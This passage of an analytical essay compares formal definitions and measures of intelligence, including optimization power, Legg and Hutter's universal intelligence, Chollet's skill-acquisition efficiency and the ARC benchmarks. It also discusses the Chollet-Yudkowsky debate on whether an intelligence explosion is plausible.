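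That dispute was about forecasting, but it is reasonable to demand nearby tests for a measure of intelligence too. Board games and small puzzles are the obvious places to test optimization power, since Yudkowsky thought it could be calculated exactly there. But Shane Legg's objection about small, easy targets is also most damaging in those settings.

### One number from many environments

Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter still proposed a way to measure intelligence with a single number. They describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate for Yudkowsky and Hanson's volume, noticed that this resembles optimization power. If only a few patterns of action earn much reward, an agent that acts at random will rarely find one, and an intelligent agent will find one much more often.

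Their formal measure, universal intelligence, takes every computable environment, multiplies the agent's expected reward there by a weight, and adds up the results:

Universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2<sup>−K</sup> × expected reward

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rewards are capped to keep the sum finite.

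The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are just two environments, a maze and an auction, and two agents with opposite strengths. In one language the maze takes 1 bit to describe and the auction takes 3, and in another these lengths are reversed.

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in auction | Score if maze is shorter | Score if auction is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
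| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Neither agent has changed, but the language decides which one is more intelligent.

The choice of language hardly matters for many purposes, because a program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, which limits how much the lengths of their descriptions can differ. But universal intelligence weights each environment exponentially by its description length, so a difference of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

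In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how much scores can depend on the choice of language. They considered languages that give most of the weight to an environment where an agent that departs even once from a particular policy never gets any reward again. With a suitable language, any computable policy, even repeating the same action forever, can score as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the top score under a given language, can score close to zero under a different one. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

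Nobody would pick such a language in practice, and a more natural one might give sensible rankings. But those rankings would then depend on a judgment about which languages are natural, which the mathematics was supposed to replace. Optimization power has the same weakness because it requires a choice about how to weight outcomes. Universal intelligence replaces that with a choice about how to weight environments.

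Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that every choice of weights has this problem. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they think there are far too many kinds of goals and environments to list and weight without being arbitrary. Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an about equally plausible Model Y will always give a very different answer. For instance, it is hard to decide how much weight seeing objects in a cluttered room should get relative to solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

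Using human tasks as the standard doesn't help, in their view, because people are narrow too. We can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or sense electric fields in water, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, much as people misread optical illusions, and neither failure shows how capable the system is overall. For the same reason, a high IQ test score doesn't establish that an AI has the wider abilities that the score might indicate in a person.

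Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no set of weights for different abilities is uniquely correct, but how much this undermines a single scale depends on how often reasonable weights produce different rankings. If one system beats another at everything, every set of positive weights ranks it higher. If systems that are good at one thing are usually good at the rest, most sensible weights will give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept part of this, since they say a linear scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated.

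### Correlated test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the correlations are substantial. Psychologists have found it extremely difficult to design mental tests that don't correlate, and they call the common factor g. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used g as evidence that powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered.

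Hanson answered, in a summary that Yudkowsky and Hanson reprint, that the correlations have other possible causes. People may choose partners of similar ability, so unrelated advantages collect in the same families. Being good at one task may help with another. Some general feature of brain chemistry may affect all abilities. None of these explanations requires clever people to have a piece of mental architecture that others lack.

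His 2014 essay adds that a common factor would appear even if the brain's parts varied independently, because most tasks use many parts. Suppose the mind has 100 modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and each test score is the sum of the qualities of 50 modules picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25 modules, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A statistician would find a strong general factor, although no single thing makes people better at everything.

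This undermines the inference from g to a single mechanism, but g can still be a useful summary. An average of many test scores may predict how someone will do on the next test, whatever causes the scores to correlate.

AI systems show a similar pattern. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found positive correlations and a strong general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) explained the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one factor did. The number of factors evidently depends on which models and tests are used.

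Ilić and Gignac also found that models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) tended to score higher on the general factor. This weakens the factor as support for Yudkowsky's definition, because model size is one of the resources he wanted to divide out. A general factor across models of very different sizes may partly measure how much computing their makers could afford.

A common factor is also less informative about two systems near the top. Two models can tie on an index that averages dozens of benchmarks even though one is clearly better at a particular research group's everyday work, because the index and the group's work weight the same abilities differently.

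Such a case wouldn't refute the correlations. Height matters a great deal in basketball, even though you can't tell from height which of two seven-footers is the better player. Anyone choosing between the two models would still need to know what the work was.

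## Chollet's alternative: intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. An intelligent system, in this sense, needs little built-in knowledge or training data to become good at something new. Chollet argued that skill at a task doesn't reveal intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by adding knowledge or data. Two systems can therefore do the same work equally well but have learned it in very different ways. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to traveling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places.

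### Buying skill

A developer can make a program play a particular game well by writing in everything that experts know about the game. The program then starts with strong priors, Chollet's term for the knowledge built into a system before it is given a task. The developer can also supply enormous amounts of practice. With enough recorded positions, the program could find the one most similar to the current position and copy the best move. Either program might beat every human and still be unable to play well if the rules changed.

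Optimization power doesn't measure how a system arrives at its choices. Suppose a chess program has 32 legal moves at each of 40 turns and always picks the best one. Random choices would match all 40 picks once in 2<sup>200</sup> attempts on average, so the program scores 200 bits, whether it worked the moves out, got them from a grandmaster or copied them from a giant table.

Chollet thinks people once took chess as a test of intelligence because humans have to learn it, and learning it well draws on abilities that are useful elsewhere. A machine can play well without that learning. In his view, crediting the machine with intelligence confuses a process, the programmers' thinking, with the artifact it produced. Yudkowsky had instead credited Deep Blue itself, since it had to find its own moves. But those moves are almost no evidence of whether Deep Blue could have learned checkers, which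 is the kind of ability Chollet's definition is about.

### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from what it learns. During training, the learner receives a curriculum, a series of situations with feedback, and produces a program for doing the task. The test then measures how well that program performs. The formula has these parts:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks under consideration. Each task has a weight, w, for how much we value skill at it.
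- **The skill threshold**, θ, is the score that counts as good enough on a task.
- **Priors**, P, are the share of the solution that the learner's starting state already supplies. "The solution" here means the shortest program that reaches the threshold.
- **Experience**, E, is the relevant new information that the learner receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. Information counts again if the learner failed to absorb it the first time.
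- **Generalization difficulty**, GD, is the share of the solution that the learner's starting state and the best possible summary of the training examples don't supply. It is zero if the test only repeats the training.

For each task, the formula divides generalization difficulty by priors plus experience:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [w × θ × sum over curricula of (p × GD / (P + E))]

Here p is the probability of each curriculum, and the sum includes only curricula that bring the learner up to the threshold. Summing over curricula prevents a learner from getting a high score just because one teacher happened to choose the perfect examples.

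### Same bits, different learners

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two systems learn a new board game. Both reach a skill threshold of 0.8 and achieve a result that only one in 1,024 possible outcomes would match, which is 10 bits. For simplicity, there is one task with a weight of 1, and each system has only one possible curriculum.

| System | Optimization power | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Chollet's score |
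|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8 |
| B | 10 bits | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.08 |

System B needed repeated exposure to the same lessons, so its experience was longer than the whole solution. B plays as well as A, but A is ten times as intelligent by this measure.

Suppose B's developers had instead written in most of the strategy, so that its priors were 0.9, its experience 0.05 and its generalization difficulty 0.05. It would score about 0.04. Built-in knowledge lowers the score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by leaving less for the system to work out. A program that can only print ten million zeros scores zero because it has nothing left to work out. Chollet's measure excludes that program on a single task, whereas Yudkowsky needed the "cross-domain" requirement to exclude it.

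### Comparing the definitions

| | Efficient cross-domain optimization | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | How small a share of outcomes is as good as the result | Skill at tasks that require generalization |
| What it is divided by | Resources used | Priors and experience |
| Computing resources | Part of what we divide by | Absent from the core formula |
| What the number describes | An outcome, then the process credited with it | A learner |

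Chollet's divisor has a clear advantage over Yudkowsky's because it adds priors and experience, which are both amounts of information, while the resources in Yudkowsky's ratio have no common unit. Differences in wealth also stop being a problem, because rich and poor people who take the same test get the same controls.

A drawback of Chollet's measure is that it ignores how much computation a machine uses. Imagine two machines that learn to solve logical formulas from the same few examples. One needs a second for each formula, while the other tries every combination of values and needs longer than the age of the universe. If both eventually get the right answers, the measure can't separate them, because it depends on program length, not running time. *On the Measure of Intelligence* mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be included, but adding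 them would bring back the problem of finding a common unit.

Some people will also feel that there is more to intelligence than learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skill is a sign of intelligence but doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. For example, a brilliant engineer who can no longer form new memories may learn very little, but it would be strange to call her unintelligent while she is solving a hard problem with what she already knows.

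### Old objections to the new measure

Chollet's formula requires someone to pick the tasks, weight them and decide how likely each curriculum is, much as optimization power requires an outcome measure. As with universal intelligence, changing the weights can change which of two systems ranks higher. Chollet himself regards the value of a task as subjective, and he thinks a useful scope for AI research is the range of tasks that humans can learn.

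The formula is also impossible to calculate, because priors, experience and generalization difficulty all rely on Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can find the shortest program for every output. The choice of programming language matters too. Its effect is milder than in universal intelligence because Chollet uses ratios of lengths rather than exponential weights, but a translation program a few thousand bits long can still outweigh a solution of a few hundred bits.

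Yudkowsky could calculate optimization power exactly for a small puzzle. But to apply Chollet's formula to a modern language model, we would need to know how much of a puzzle's solution is already present in the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can estimate that, even roughly.

In practice, Chollet assumes the priors instead of measuring them. The tests he designed use only "core knowledge", the basic notions of objects, space, number and purposeful action that developmental psychologists think humans have from very early in life. The tests are reasonable for comparing machines with people, but they are much less informative about a machine with different starting knowledge. Such a machine might learn to navigate by electric fields from two examples but do very badly with colored shapes.

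### The ARC benchmarks

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The small number of examples limits experience, and every puzzle is different, so memorized answers shouldn't help. If everyone brings similar priors and gets the same examples, a higher score should mean a more efficient learner.

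*On the Measure of Intelligence* lists several weaknesses in this plan. Chollet had not measured how much generalization the puzzles require, had not shown that a good score predicts anything else, and thought that a thousand puzzles might not be varied enough. An early sign of trouble came in the first public contest, in 2020, when the winner got about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

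A second version, ARC-AGI-2, requires longer chains of reasoning. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score in the annual contest, where systems have to run offline, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

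That is an enormous gain in skill, but some of it may have come from practice on similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with both grid benchmarks, intentionally or not. While solving a test puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numerical code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. In Chollet's terms, that practice is part of the model's priors by the time it takes the test, but the benchmark's scoring doesn't account for priors greater than a person's.

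#### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes to finish each level compared with a typical successful human tester:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The foundation caps the credit for beating the human, gives later levels more weight and averages the results over all the games.

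This comes closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct answers does, because each action is a piece of experience. It also differs from optimization power, which doesn't depend on how many actions a player takes before winning. The designers aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from the easy opening ones. Any win on such a level therefore counts as at least 13 bits of optimization power relative to random play.

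In March 2026 every frontier model scored under 1%. Mowshowitz reported that by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines the earlier GPT-6 Astra more closely. On the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a human, although the testers had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after learning to win. These results are evidence about the experience term in Chollet's formula, because they show that the best models now learn unfamiliar games of this kind from fewer interactions than most people do.

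It is weaker evidence about the formula as a whole, because the test doesn't measure priors. The private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, which makes memorization harder, but outsiders can't tell how many similar games a model practiced on beforehand. The test doesn't measure computation either, since a model may reason for any length of time between actions. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses. The higher cost doesn't count against Astra on Chollet's core measure, although it would on Yudkowsky's.

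The score also depends on how much the setup lets a model remember. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics while doing badly at these games. Keeping its own reasoning doesn't give a model any knowledge of the games, and a person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would struggle too. The adapted score therefore seems the fairer measure of the whole system.

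Other additions do supply knowledge. In one of the foundation's trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a game without added software and 97.1% with software that researchers had tailored to a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. The researchers' understanding of certain games had become part of the system's priors. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 99% on the public games with unmodified models, which wrote each game's rules as a program and tested it. This method is more general, but the public games are easier, and a high score on them doesn't establish how well the method would work on other games.

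ARC Prize doesn't regard the results as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive but thought the key unknown was how robustly it can model new situations (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion

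Chollet and Yudkowsky argued directly two years before Chollet published his formula. Chollet's November 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, denied that an AI could improve itself into something vastly beyond humanity. He argued that a mind is always specialized for some environment and that its achievements depend on its body, its tools and the civilization around it. People with extraordinary IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things, which suggested to him that circumstances usually limit what people achieve. He added that science already improves its own tools, yet progresses at a roughly steady rate because each advance is harder than the last.

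In December, Yudkowsky answered Chollet's appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem by arguing that our world is orderly enough for one kind of mind to do well at many things. He thought the differences between people were the wrong comparison, since they are tiny next to the difference between people and chimpanzees, and no upbringing would enable a chimpanzee to reach the Moon. He also argued that science has relied on much the same human brains throughout its history, so we can't infer from its steady pace what happens when the brains improve too.

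Yudkowsky is more convincing on the first two points. Great achievements may require a surrounding civilization, but chimpanzees can live in ours without contributing to physics. On the third point, he showed only that Chollet's evidence doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The history of science is still at least some evidence about a separate question, how quickly improvements would get harder for an AI that redesigns itself.

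Chollet's later definition gave him a different argument, that intelligence has an upper limit. In March 2026 he wrote that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." On this view, little improvement is possible once intelligence is near that bound. He thought that clever people are already fairly close to it and can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory, from external tools.

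There is good reason to expect a limit on how efficiently a learner can acquire skill, because it needs a certain amount of information to tell the right answer from the wrong ones and can't extract information that the evidence doesn't contain. But people may not be near that limit. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline, which looks like more than a marginal improvement. Chollet could fairly answer that the baseline came from ordinary members of the public rather than the cleverest people, and that the games are a narrow sample.

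In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell accepts that there is a bound and that humans are close to it, but only for the kinds of problems human minds evolved to handle. He points out that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to relate them a few at a time. His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on thousands of interactions at once.

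The point about notebooks weakens Chollet's claim that tools can make up the difference. AlphaFold is a poor counterexample to the conversion ratio, though, because it learned from a huge collection of known protein structures. By Chollet's definition, its skill came from data rather than efficient learning, but that doesn't make the skill less useful. A limit on how much a machine can learn from each observation doesn't limit how many observations it can collect, or how far it can then steer the world, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to measure.
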